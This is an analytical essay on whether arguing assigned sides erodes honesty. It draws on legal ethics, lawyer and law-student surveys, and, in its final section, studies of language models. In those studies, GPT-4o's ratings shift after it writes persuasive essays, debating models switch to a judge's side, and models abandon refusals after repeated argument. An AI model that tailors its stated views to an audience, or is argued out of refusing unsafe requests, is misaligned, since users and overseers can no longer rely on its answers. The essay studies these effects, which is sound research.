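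Johnson also answered that a lawyer does not know whether a cause is good or bad until the judge decides. An argument that fails to convince the lawyer may convince the judge, and then the lawyer was wrong. This is a sensible answer when the question is whether the liability limit protects Northgate, because Reyes could easily be mistaken about the law. But it doesn't help with facts. Reyes knows that Mrs. Lowe told Cole about the leak, and a verdict can't change whether she did.

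The claim about what everyone understands is fairly secure when the listener is a judge and the subject is the law. The professional rules also support it, since Rule 3.4(e) forbids lawyers to give their personal opinions at trial, so nobody should take an argument for one. When a lawyer does vouch for something, as in "my witness is in the hospital and can't come today", the rules treat it as an ordinary assertion and require it to be true. The permission to argue against one's beliefs is therefore compatible with the ban on false statements, because they apply to different kinds of speech.

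Jurors are less reliable about this. In an experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967), students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Even when the students knew that the writers had been assigned a side, they rated the pro-Castro writers' true views at about 44 and the anti-Castro writers' at about 23, on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him). People apparently know that a side was assigned and still take the speaker to mean some of it. A lawyer can exploit this with a warm closing speech that never states what the lawyer believes.

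Even if the definition of lying is right, it can leave out most of what troubles people about lawyers. Daniel Markovits, in *A Modern Legal Ethics* (2008), argues that lawyers try to persuade others of things they themselves reject, and that from the lawyer's own point of view this should be called lying. Whether or not we use that word, a person can deceive with true statements and with questions. If Reyes got the jury to believe that nobody had warned Northgate, without saying anything false, she would be as much to blame as if she had said it outright.

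A lawyer who tries to create false beliefs can be compared to a poker player, but the comparison covers only some of the people in the courtroom. No one calls poker players liars for bluffing, because they have all agreed to play. Brandt and his lawyer have arguably agreed to something similar, since they can argue just as one-sidedly for Brandt. But the jurors are trying to find out what happened, and Mrs. Lowe came to court because she had information.

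Charles Curtis thought that a lawyer acts on another person's behalf and owes that person a loyalty that can occasionally require a lie, though never to the court. In *The Ethics of Advocacy* (1951), he imagined a lawyer whose fugitive client has agreed to surrender in two days. A police inspector is waiting at the lawyer's office and asks where the client is. The lawyer lies, because any hesitation would give the client away, and Curtis approved.

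Rule 4.1 now forbids the lie to the inspector. Curtis's example is also weaker than it seems, because hesitation gives the client away only if the lawyer usually answers such questions. A lawyer who always refuses to discuss where her clients are, even when she doesn't know, reveals nothing by refusing again.

Monroe Freedman based his defense of the advocate on the needs of the legal system. In a 1966 article on the three hardest questions facing criminal defense lawyers, he pointed out that they have to learn everything the client knows, keep it confidential, and be candid with the court, and that they can't always do all three. If a lawyer used a client's confession against him, or defended him less vigorously because of it, clients would stop telling their lawyers the truth. So Freedman thought a defense lawyer should put a client on the stand even when she knew he would commit perjury.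 Rule 3.3 forbids this, except where courts require the lawyer to let the defendant speak.

Richard Wasserstrom, in *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975), worried more about how much a role lets people ignore than about lies. A lawyer who helps a client do something wrong can treat the wrong as somebody else's business, and so lives in a simpler moral world than other people. Wasserstrom thought this might well be justified in criminal defense, where an individual faces the power of the state, but he doubted that the justification extended to the rest of legal practice. On that view, Freedman's argument would be hard to apply to a storage company that doesn't want to pay for a violin maker's wood.

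Markovits objects to defenses of this kind for another reason. Even if the adversary system is the best way of settling disputes, and everybody is better off if lawyers behave as they do, Reyes still has to spend her days promoting claims she thinks false or unfair. A good justification for the system may show that someone should do this work, but she could accept it and still feel that the work makes her less honest than she wants to be.

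Boswell also asked Johnson whether a lawyer might come to wear the same mask among friends. Johnson replied that a lawyer would no more do so than a man paid to tumble on his hands would go on tumbling when he ought to walk. Wasserstrom, by contrast, expected the professional way of thinking to shape the whole person. Neither Johnson nor Wasserstrom had data, and the argument about the definition of lying could not settle the question.

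### Questioning a truthful witness

Mrs. Lowe now testifies that she told Cole about the water. Reyes knows this is true. She also knows that Mrs. Lowe first gave the wrong date, went to the warehouse without her glasses, and gets flustered when pressed. May Reyes use any of this to make the jury doubt Mrs. Lowe?

Freedman's first hard question was about such a witness. His client was wrongly accused of a robbery but admitted that he had been a block away five minutes before it happened. An elderly, nervous woman who wore glasses truthfully testified to having seen him there. Freedman thought that the lawyer should try to discredit her. His example is well chosen, because disbelieving her true statement may lead the jury to the right verdict. Discrediting Mrs. Lowe would lead the jury toward the wrong verdict, because her testimony establishes a fact that decides the case.

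American criminal practice fits Freedman's view on this point. In *United States v. Wade* (1967), Justice Byron White wrote that a defense lawyer will normally confuse a witness if he can, "even a truthful one". Under the ABA's separate standards for criminal cases, defense lawyers may cross-examine vigorously when they know the witness is telling the truth, but prosecutors should not use cross-examination to discredit testimony they know to be truthful.

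No Model Rule answers Reyes's question as directly for a civil case. Rule 4.4 forbids tactics that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone. The teaching text *Bringing and Prosecuting Claims* notes that the words "substantial purpose" make the rule hard to enforce, and winning the case is a purpose. What Reyes may do therefore depends on exactly what she says.

Reyes may ask Mrs. Lowe whether she once gave a different date, because Mrs. Lowe did. She may not suggest to her that she never spoke to anyone at the desk, because no admissible evidence would support the suggestion now that Cole can't testify to his story. A barrister who knew the truth would break an express rule by making that suggestion. Reyes also may not tell the jury in her closing speech that nobody warned Northgate, because that would be a false statement of fact to the court. But she can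 probably say that a witness who is so unsure about her dates may be unsure about other things.

That last remark passes the test in the standard argument. It is true as a general observation, and Reyes has not claimed to believe that Mrs. Lowe is mistaken. But Reyes intends the jury to conclude something she knows is false. The argument shows that she has not lied, but it gives no reason to think that what she did was acceptable.

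One possible reason is that lawyers usually don't know whether a hostile witness is right, and trials would go badly if they stopped testing doubtful evidence. This justifies testing witnesses in general, but it doesn't obviously justify testing one whom the lawyer knows to be right, unless sparing her would itself cause harm. One such harm is the loss of confidentiality that concerned Freedman. If lawyers challenged every witness except those they knew to be truthful, a lawyer who asked Mrs. Lowe no questions would in effect be telling the jury what Cole had said in private.

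In practice the signal would be weak, because lawyers often decline to question a witness for tactical reasons, such as the jury liking her. Prosecutors manage under the stricter standard. Still, the worry about discouraging clients from being frank is serious in criminal cases, where the client may go to prison and the state has to prove its case whatever the defendant has done. Northgate has much less at stake, and Brandt loses whatever money Northgate saves by confusing Mrs. Lowe.

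Mrs. Lowe is in the worst position. She has no lawyer of her own, and may go home thinking that people took her for a fool or a liar. Telling her that everyone understood the questions as part of the lawyer's role would be little comfort.

Reyes could avoid most of this by asking about the substance of the report: how much water there was, whether Mrs. Lowe saw where it came from, and whether she had noticed any other damage. Honest answers might help Northgate, whose defense is that one drip did not show the roof was unsafe, and Reyes would not have to lead the jury to believe anything she knows is untrue. This might also be the better tactic, since juries tend to dislike watching a lawyer confuse a frightened witness. But if the answers were bad for Northgate and Reyes had only the muddled dates left, the American rules would allow her to use them.

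## Whether experienced advocates are less honest outside the role

Johnson thought lawyers leave their professional manner in the courtroom, and Wasserstrom doubted it. To find out who was right, a researcher would have to assign people at random to months of advocacy, then measure their honesty in a setting unrelated to arguing.

A high school whose debate club has too many applicants could come close to this. It could draw lots for places and offer the losers drama instead, since actors also say things they don't believe, but without trying to win anyone over. Six months later, a visitor with no visible link to either club would ask all the students to toss a coin ten times in private, and pay them for every toss they reported as a win. The visitor could not tell whether any one student had lied, but could estimate how much lying there was in each group. If students report all their real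 wins and claim a share *c* of their losses as wins too, the share of tosses they report as wins is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = 2r - 1$$

If half the true results are wins, a group that reports 55% wins has lied about 10% of its losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lying from 3% to 10% of losses, a researcher would need more than 300 students in each group, which few debate clubs could supply.

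Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. I also know of no well-known study of an easier kind, which would give the coin task to experienced debaters or lawyers and to similar people who had never been either. That study could show whether the groups differ, but not whether advocacy caused the difference or the people who take it up were already different.

### Bankers, scientists and coins

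In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal gave the coin test to employees of a large bank, who could earn about $20 per winning toss. Some first answered questions about their jobs, and others about their private lives. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, those asked about their private lives reported 51.6% wins, and those asked about their jobs reported 58.2%. By the formula above, the first group falsely reported roughly 3% of their losses as wins, and the second roughly 16%. The Psychologist reports that similar reminders of work made no difference to people in other professions, including IT and pharmaceuticals.

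Later tests on bankers in the Middle East and Asia Pacific did not find the effect. *The Truth-Telling of Truth-Seekers* reports two experiments with more than 1,300 scientists. In the first, fewer scientists exaggerated their wins after a reminder of their profession, the reverse of the original effect. The effects in the second were mixed.

Reminding some people of their job can show what the job brings to mind, but not how years of doing it have changed them, because the people who weren't reminded have done it just as long. It is also hard to guess whether a reminder would make lawyers more or less honest, since their rules require them to press the client's case but forbid them to lie to the judge.

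### The dispute over debating both sides

Debaters have long argued about their own honesty, mostly without data. Theodore Roosevelt wrote in his autobiography that he had no sympathy with contests in which students defended whatever side they were given. The best-known American dispute began in 1954, when the national college topic was whether the United States should recognize the Communist government of China. Tournament debaters normally argued both sides in turn, but West Point and the Naval Academy would not let their students argue for recognition.

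Their worry was political, but it led to an argument about sincerity. Richard Murphy, a professor of speech, argued in *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* (1957) that debate is a form of public speaking and that public speakers commit themselves to what they say. He thought a student should study a question until he knows where he stands and then argue only for that side. Defenders of the tournaments, such as Nicholas Cripe, replied that a round is an educational exercise and that nobody takes it for a statement of belief.

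Dennis Day went further in *The Ethics of Democratic Debate* (1966). He argued that a democracy can't decide well unless it hears the full case for each side, including sides that few people are willing to defend, so speaking for a view one rejects may be a duty. Ronald Walter Greene and Darrin Hicks, in *Lost Convictions* (2005), noticed that the student then no longer has to be committed to the claim she is defending, because she is supposed to be committed to the process of debate instead. They were suspicious of this change and saw the practice as a way of producing a kind of liberal citizen who suited America's picture of itself in the Cold War.

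Murphy objects that debaters who argue an assigned side are insincere while speaking, and that insincere speaking becomes a habit. The first complaint is weak if the audience knows how sides are assigned. Murphy's remedy, that debaters speak only for what they believe, could make matters worse, because listeners would then have good reason to take every speech as sincere, and a debater who exaggerated her confidence would mislead them. The second complaint is a prediction about people, and we can't learn whether it is true from Day's theory of democracy or Greene and Hicks's history.

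Competitive debate does have rules against one sort of dishonesty, the misuse of sources. In the American formats that rely on research, debaters read out extracts from published work. The organizations that govern school and college debate forbid them to invent a source, change words so as to alter the author's conclusion, or "clip" an extract, which means skipping part of it while claiming to have read it all. Breaking these rules can lose a debater the round. A debater may argue for a conclusion she rejects, but when she says that a newspaper printed a sentence, she is vouching that it did. The rules for lawyers are much the same in this respect.

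The existence of the rules shows that some debaters are tempted, but not how many give in or whether they would also lie elsewhere. Counting proven cases wouldn't help much, because at many tournaments a debater who formally accuses an opponent and can't prove it loses the round, which discourages accusations based only on suspicion. The rules also apply to quotations, so they would cover little of what is said in the format Rooney took part in, where teams speak from memory and notes, and her invented history of Bosnia would not have broken any rule.

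### What lawyers say they would do for a client

Lawyers have answered more direct questions. *Gender and Attorney Negotiation Ethics* (Hinshaw and Alberts, 2012) describes a survey, first published in 2011, of 734 lawyers from around Phoenix and St. Louis. They read about a client who believed that his former girlfriend had infected him with a fatal virus. She believed it too, because he had told her. The two sides were about to negotiate how much she would pay to avoid a lawsuit. Just before the meeting, the client told his lawyer that the test had been wrong and he was healthy. He was still angry, and he wanted the lawyer to keep the test error secret.

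The lawyers said whether they would agree. Those who did not agree then considered a milder request, to reveal the truth only if the other side asked about it.

| Request | Would agree | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet about the new result | 19% | 62% | 19% |
| Keep quiet unless asked (592 lawyers) | 13% | 64% | 23% |
| Both requests taken together | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The right answer to both was to refuse. Lawyers usually don't have to volunteer facts that hurt a client, but here the client had created the false belief himself and was about to be paid because of it, which is fraud. A lawyer who couldn't talk him out of it should have withdrawn.

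Three in ten lawyers said they would help with a fraud, but their reasons make this look less like ordinary dishonesty. Those who agreed to the first request rated possible reasons from 1 to 10. They gave 9.63 to the confidentiality rules and 9.60 to attorney-client privilege, but only 3.75 to the concern that disclosure would compromise their role as a zealous advocate. Many lawyers had misunderstood the rules. About a quarter of the whole sample did not think that silence would be a misrepresentation, and in a subgroup of 617, more than half wrongly thought that the rules protected the client's secret.

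People do give respectable reasons for a choice after they have made it, so the ratings may make the lawyers look better than they should. But misunderstanding can't fully explain who agreed to help and who didn't. If more than half thought the secret was protected and only 30% agreed to keep it, at least a fifth of the lawyers held the mistaken belief and still would not commit to helping.

Hinshaw, Reilly and Schneider (2013), in *Attorneys and Negotiation Ethics*, reviewed their studies of this kind and concluded that most lawyers follow a norm of ethical negotiation, though sometimes nearly a third do not. They blame a shallow grasp of complicated rules, excessive zeal for clients, and the law's tendency to attract competitive people. They also note that their respondents had no real client to please or fee to lose, so lawyers in practice may behave worse.

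These surveys give little evidence about honesty outside the role. The lawyer in the virus case is negotiating for a client, and she might never hide such a thing for her own benefit. The survey also included only lawyers, and three in ten accountants or nurses might well agree to keep quiet for someone who was relying on them.

The answers by length of career are more useful, and they don't suggest that advocacy gradually wears honesty down. Experience made no significant difference on the first request. On the milder one, 21% of those with less than ten years in the profession would have agreed, compared with 11% of those with twenty years or more, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Veterans were also better at recognizing that silence would mislead (69% against 55%), though slightly worse on confidentiality. However, these figures compare different people, not the same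 people over time, and some of the least honest lawyers may have lost their licenses or left the profession before their twentieth year.

### Law students before and after ethics classes

Saito (2017), in *Do Professional Ethics Make Negotiators Unethical?*, tried to observe the change as it happened. He surveyed 110 students at five leading American law schools. Of these, 58 had already studied professional ethics or negotiation, and 52 had not. The students imagined representing a parent in a divorce. In one case, the client had repeatedly failed to provide the child with basic necessities but still wanted custody. The client asked the lawyer not to mention the neglect "if possible".

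| Would the student reveal the neglect? | Before ethics teaching | After ethics teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, unprompted | 44% | 10% |
| Only if asked explicitly | 38% | 57% |
| No | 17% | 33% |

Saito concludes that legal education makes students less truthful and less concerned about third parties. The fall from 44% to 10% is far too large to be chance. But students who have taken the class know the confidentiality rule, so much of the fall could come from learning what the job is, even though Saito thinks that the words "if possible" left them free to speak and that silence could count as misrepresentation here. The rise in flat refusals, from 17% to 33%, is more worrying, because those students would not disclose the neglect even to someone who asked. Tested separately, that rise just misses statistical significance.

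The other cases don't show a general decline in honesty. When the client was hiding $1 million, about 40% of each group would have revealed it unprompted. When the amount was $100, the trained students were somewhat less forthcoming, but the difference was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. When the secret was that the child would rather live with the other parent, the groups gave nearly the same answers.

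The students also weren't randomly assigned to take ethics. Those who had taken it were mostly further along in law school, so something else that happens there could explain the results. Saito adjusted for year of study and still found the effect on the neglect question, but with 110 people and such a close correlation between year of study and taking ethics, the adjustment can't do much to separate the two.

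A different survey asked law students about lying for their own gain. Australasian Lawyer's *Study* reports that Richard Moorhead and colleagues asked 441 students in England and Wales and 569 in the United States to imagine being five hours short of the billing target for a bonus of £3,000 or $5,000. One in four would consider inventing the hours. Padding a bill is not advocacy, so this survey is closer to the question of what advocates do when they speak for themselves. But without an equivalent figure for another group, such as medical students, we can't tell whether one in four is high.

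### Why misconduct records can't give a rate

It might seem better to look at what lawyers have actually done. In any given year, state authorities publicly discipline well under 1% of American lawyers, often for neglecting clients or mishandling their money. Suppose that 0.15% of the lawyers in some state are disciplined for deceit each year. Two very different states could produce that figure:

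| Lawyers who deceive someone in a year | Share of them caught and disciplined | Share of all lawyers disciplined |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 200 | 0.15% |
| 0.3% | 1 in 2 | 0.15% |

Lies told in negotiation are probably rarely caught, since the victim of a successful lie never learns of it. *Settlement Malpractice* notes that clients file thousands of complaints against their lawyers every year, but surprisingly few reported cases and bar complaints are about settlements.

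False statements to courts are easier to detect, because there is an opponent and a written record. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of more than a thousand cases in which someone filed material that an AI tool had invented. But many of those people had no lawyer, and most of the lawyers seem to have been careless rather than deceitful. The list has grown so fast because invented precedents are easy to check, and it doesn't measure how often lawyers subtly distort the facts.

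Disciplinary records and surveys can give different pictures of who is honest. Hinshaw and Alberts cite a study of discipline in 2000, in which the number of women disciplined was less than half what their share of the profession would predict. In their own survey, women were no more likely than men to refuse the client's first request, and less likely to refuse the second (53% against 68%). Perhaps women more often work in jobs that attract few complaints, or perhaps the survey's single scenario, about a virus, is a poor test of character. Either way, at least one of these measures is a bad guide to honesty. *Optimistic Overconfidence* notes that lawyers tend to rate themselves as more honest than other lawyers, so asking them to assess themselves wouldn't settle the question.

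### Luban on integrity

A well-known theory predicts that lawyers' standards will slip. *Integrity* (Luban, 2003), an essay by a legal philosopher at Georgetown, starts from the idea that a person has integrity when her conduct and principles agree. People want that agreement and feel dissonance without it. A lawyer whose client wants her to cheat can restore it by refusing, and perhaps by resigning, which is a great sacrifice, or she can keep her job and let her principles change until the cheating no longer bothers her. Luban argues that she ends up feeling she has integrity either way.

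The tuition-fee experiment only partly supports this, because students' attitudes moved a little whether or not they were free to refuse, and discomfort did not seem to drive the change. If choice really doesn't matter, a junior lawyer's attitudes could shift by some route other than dissonance, even if she thinks her boss made her argue the case.

There is a larger gap in the argument. A lawyer who has misled someone can make peace with it in several ways:

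- She can decide that what she said was true after all.
- She can decide that misleading people isn't so bad.
- She can decide that it is bad in general but that her role required it.

Of the three, only the second is a loss of candor that she would probably carry outside her work. The first is self-persuasion, which doesn't change her standards. The third is what Johnson had in mind, and it is confined to her work. The dissonance experiments mostly measured changes of the first kind, in opinions about fees or dull tasks. Festinger and Carlsmith did not ask their men whether they now thought less badly of lying, which Luban would need to know.

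### Four possible causes

If somebody ran the coin test and found that lawyers lied more than other people, that alone would not show that arguing had made them dishonest.

| Cause | Honesty before becoming a lawyer | Honesty after leaving the law | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law attracts less honest people | Already lower | Still lower | Admitting different people |
| Training or practice changes them | Normal | Possibly still lower | Training them differently |
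| The job rewards deception | Normal | Normal | Changing the rewards and penalties |
| They misunderstand the rules | Normal | Normal | Explaining the rules |

The coin test could hardly detect misunderstanding, since people know whether a coin landed heads or tails. In the negotiation surveys, misunderstanding is the explanation with the best direct evidence. Researchers could check how much it matters by explaining the rule to half of the lawyers before asking what they would do. If those lawyers still agreed to hide the test result, they were using confidentiality as an excuse.

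Some experimental evidence supports selection, though it doesn't come from lawyers. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* reports that people who chose a version of a prediction task in which they could cheat claimed more correct predictions than people who were assigned that version by chance. An entry fee deterred some people, but those who paid it cheated more. If law or debate offers more opportunities to deceive than other pursuits, it may attract people who want them. Saito also describes a small study by Andrew Hogan, who gave 112 first-year law students the same negotiation problems that earlier researchers had given to 15 and 30 lawyers. The students' answers were much like the lawyers', as one would expect if lawyers arrive with their standards already formed, or if nothing about the law, including who enters it, makes any difference.

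On training, there is Saito's result and a suggestion from Cohen, Helzer and Creo (2022). *Honesty Among Lawyers* surveyed 215 American lawyers about situations in which the rules leave disclosure up to them. Those who thought of negotiation as a game were less inclined to be honest, and lawyers with stronger moral character were less inclined to think of it that way. Cohen and colleagues expect law schools to reduce honest disclosure if "thinking like a lawyer" means learning to see negotiation as a game. But they measured views the lawyers already held, so they can't say whether training produced those views. Competitive debaters would be a good group to test, because debate is a game and researchers could see whether debaters still treat conversations as games after the round is over.

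## Language models that argue a side within one conversation

Unlike a student who has written in favor of higher fees, a language model does not remember arguing a side after the conversation ends, because the conversation does not change its weights. Arguing can still affect what the model writes later in the same conversation, since it produces each new word from all the text so far, including its own. That text is the model's *context*, and a change in its answers caused by earlier text in the conversation is an *in-context shift*.

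### GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried the essay experiment on GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT when they collected their data in October 2024. In the first of two studies, they asked for 50 essays presenting Vladimir Putin as a good leader and 50 presenting him as a bad one, each in a separate conversation. Following the usual high-choice script, they told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" its side, but that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. In 50 further conversations, it wrote about the normal distribution instead.

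The researchers then told GPT-4o that its next task was unrelated, and asked it to rate Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision on seven-point scales. They told it to disregard the essay and give its "true perceptions". Without that instruction, the request for a flattering essay might have led the model to give high ratings that matched the researchers' apparent opinion of Putin. Even with the instruction, its ratings were higher after a positive essay than after one about statistics (*d* = 2.16), and lower after a negative one (*d* = 1.80).

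Lehr and colleagues note that effects in people are much smaller, but *d* exaggerates the difference. It divides the shift by the spread of scores, which in a human experiment comes from disagreement between people, but here comes from asking one model the same question many times. A model that answers consistently can therefore have a very large *d* after a modest shift. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one. If each essay accounts for half of that, it moved the rating by an eighth of the scale's range. The students who wrote about tuition fees moved by half a point on a nine-point scale, or a sixteenth of its range. GPT-4o therefore moved about twice as far as the students, rather than the seven times that *d* would suggest.

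In half of the second study's 900 conversations, GPT-4o got the same apparent choice as before. In the other half, the researchers told it that it must write for a particular side and ended with a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the average of the whole study.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
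|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | -0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | -0.91 | -1.08 |

GPT-4o's ratings shifted a lot even when it was told which essay to write. Giving it an apparent choice increased each essay's effect, relative to the statistics essay, by about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly a third. Both increases were statistically significant. The increase for the negative essay is easy to miss in the table because the choice wording also raised ratings slightly for all the essays.

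GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had more choice, and better essays might have influenced its ratings more. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5, a model from another company, score all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how favorable they were. Adjusting for those scores barely changed the effect of choice. The researchers reasoned that if the essay were only influencing later text, it should do so equally whether or not the model had chosen its side. They concluded that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of the human sense of self, though they deny that this implies consciousness.

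### Whether the model has to write the essay itself

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, rejected that reasoning. Everything a model writes depends on its context, including the sentence offering a choice. Small changes in wording often have large and unexpected effects on a model's output, so different outputs from two prompts are not evidence of a self.

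They also repeated the first study three times with a change. In some conversations GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the researchers pasted a finished essay into their own message. The ratings followed the essay either way, in the chat window, through the programming interface, and when the researchers put the whole exchange into one block of text.

This is a serious problem for the first study as evidence of dissonance, because a person who reads someone else's essay has no act of her own to feel uneasy about. But it doesn't undermine the second study, because Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choice and orders. An effect in every condition also doesn't show that writing an essay has no more influence than reading one. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues said that they had only ever claimed mimicry of human dissonance, and that new data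 refuted the criticism.

### A choice effect that people did not show

Having a choice affected how far GPT-4o's attitude shifted, an effect that 39 laboratories had failed to find in thousands of students. The students who were told to write shifted as far as those who could refuse, so GPT-4o's large shift when it had no choice matches the best human evidence. Lehr and colleagues thought this shift was unusual because, according to dissonance theory, people who have no choice should hardly change.

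Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of Lehr's coauthors, had objected that students in the low-choice group still felt fairly free. The model got blunter orders than the students did. If Harmon-Jones is right, people would also show a choice effect when given orders that blunt. That might reconcile the two results, but it wouldn't explain why an order should make a difference to a language model.

At least three explanations are possible. The arguments for and against them here are inferences, and neither Lehr and colleagues nor their critics ran the tests needed to tell which explanation is right.

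GPT-4o may be reproducing textbook accounts of these experiments, since Lehr and colleagues used the script that those accounts contain. The model's training text presumably included decades of such accounts and very few descriptions of a replication published in 2024.

GPT-4o may instead be following cues in its context. A favorable opinion is a natural continuation of a transcript in which a writer was free to criticize Putin but praised him. The praise is weaker evidence of what the writer thinks if the transcript contains "I insist". A program that continues transcripts is in the same position as Bem's outside observer. The check on essay quality can't rule this out, because the prompt is still in the context when GPT-4o rates Putin.

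The remaining possibility is the one Lehr and colleagues favor, that the model keeps some internal representation of itself as the one who chose.

The results for the negative essay favor cues over anything like dissonance, which requires the essay to conflict with the writer's view. GPT-4o's written answers sometimes placed Putin between "slightly" and "somewhat" bad, so an essay against him probably did not conflict with the view the model would have given anyway. Yet choice strengthened the negative essay's effect about as much as the positive one's.

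Two experiments could separate the explanations. Both would use identical essays in every condition and vary only whether the writer was given a choice or an order. In the first, GPT-4o would read a transcript in which another writer received the choice or the order, then give its own opinion of Putin. In the second, researchers would briefly train a copy of the model on invented articles reporting that people change their minds *more* when under orders, then repeat the original study.

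| Explanation | When another writer got the choice or order | After training on the invented articles |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook accounts | Choice effect disappears | Choice effect shrinks or reverses |
| Cues in the context | Choice effect remains | Choice effect remains |
| A representation of itself | Choice effect disappears | Choice effect remains |

Cues seem the most likely explanation, because GPT-4o's ratings also shifted toward the side taken in essays it had not written. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and wording that influences one model may not affect another, so both experiments should include several newer models.

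### Debaters with views of their own

Lehr and colleagues compared groups of conversations, so they did not need to know beforehand what GPT-4o thought of Putin. Carro and colleagues recorded each model's view before the debates. Their debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of the 145 questions that passed their stability test was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

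The researchers told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. When they described the judge as likely to disagree with the model's recorded view, the models often switched to the judge's side. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. When the researchers didn't describe the judge, the models rarely switched.

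The models were instructed to win, so these switches are not evidence that their views had changed or that they were being dishonest. The switches resemble the way speakers slant a description for money, which did not seem to affect what those speakers remembered. They wouldn't have helped the models win, because Carro and colleagues told the real judge, a smaller model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective and gave it no personality.

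Every pair of models then debated every question, with three speeches of about 200 words each. Carro and colleagues summarized the results with Elo ratings, which chess also uses. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Carro and colleagues rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its recorded view and debates in which it opposed that view. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when defending their own view. The researchers take this as support for AI debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

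Another explanation is that the judge already agreed with the models' own views. Many of the questions, such as whether a judge in court should accept a bribe, have a fairly obvious answer. The debaters and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably give the same answer to these, so a model defending its own view also has the easier case and a judge that already agrees. In the debates where both sides wrote their speeches simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing for it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's own views probably mattered a lot. Having every model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but doesn't correct for the judge's views. A fairer test would use only questions on which the two debaters disagree, and judges who lean each way.

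The researchers also had a version of GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view, without telling it which were which. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues call this paradoxical. They suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, but they doubt that findings about human lying apply to AI.

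The two results are easier to reconcile if the judge's own opinion affected the verdicts. A model that opposes taking bribes can say so in a sentence, while one that has to defend it must find reasons and examples. The second argument may be better made and still fail to convince a judge who thinks bribery is wrong. It would be reassuring for AI debate if judges could reject good arguments for false answers, but a problem if they did so only when they already had some idea of the truth.

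Carro and colleagues did not ask the models for their views again after the debates, so their study can't show whether arguing changed them.

### What happens after an opponent has answered

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired models from different families that had given opposite answers to a question, and had each argue for its own answer. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would help with and the other would refuse as unsafe. After ten rounds, the researchers asked the original question again.

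| Model | Changed its stated answer | Moved towards the opposite answer, on a 100-point scale | Changed what it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 points | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 points | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 19.1 points | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 points | 17.8% |

These shifts are the opposite of self-persuasion, because each model moved away from the side it had argued. People who defended their own politics against a capable chatbot shifted in a similar way. GPT-5 changed its answer after slightly more than half of the debates, so its first answer did not help predict its second.

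Some of this movement may have been reasonable. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused risky requests, which made it more likely to persuade the other model that a request was harmful. The instructions were also mild. The models were to discuss how best to respond to a user and could argue for their own view, but there was no prize for winning.

Models that compete to win can overestimate their chances. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models bet on their own chances of winning throughout each debate. In 62% of the debates between different models, both put their chances above 75%, though the two could not add up to more than 100%. Some became more confident even when debating a copy of themselves, where the correct estimate is 50%. A DeepSeek model's estimate rose from 62% at the opening speech to 70% at the closing one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from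 70% to 76%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changed. Human debaters also overrate their side's case. But a model can expect to win without thinking its position is true, so researchers would have to ask it directly about the position to learn whether its view of that had changed too.

Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *Bias in the Mirror*, tested how a debate affects a model that only reads it. Two copies of a model argued for and against a statement, and a third copy rated its agreement with the statement from -10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. Most statements came from a political questionnaire, but some were nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

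| Average change in rating | GPT-4 | Llama 70B | Qwen2 72B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After rewording the statement | 1.09 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| After a debate with two competent sides | 2.49 | 3.45 | 0.28 | 1.85 |
| After a debate in which the side it favored argued badly | 3.39 | 3.60 | 0.05 | 4.79 |

Qwen2's rating changed less after a debate than after a rewording, so the debates may have had no effect on it. The other three models' ratings changed by more than rewording can explain, even though those models hadn't argued for anything. So a debater that changes its answer after a debate may be responding to the transcript as any reader would. To show that arguing itself has an effect, researchers would have to compare debaters with copies that had only read the same debate. Neither Rennard and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues made that comparison.

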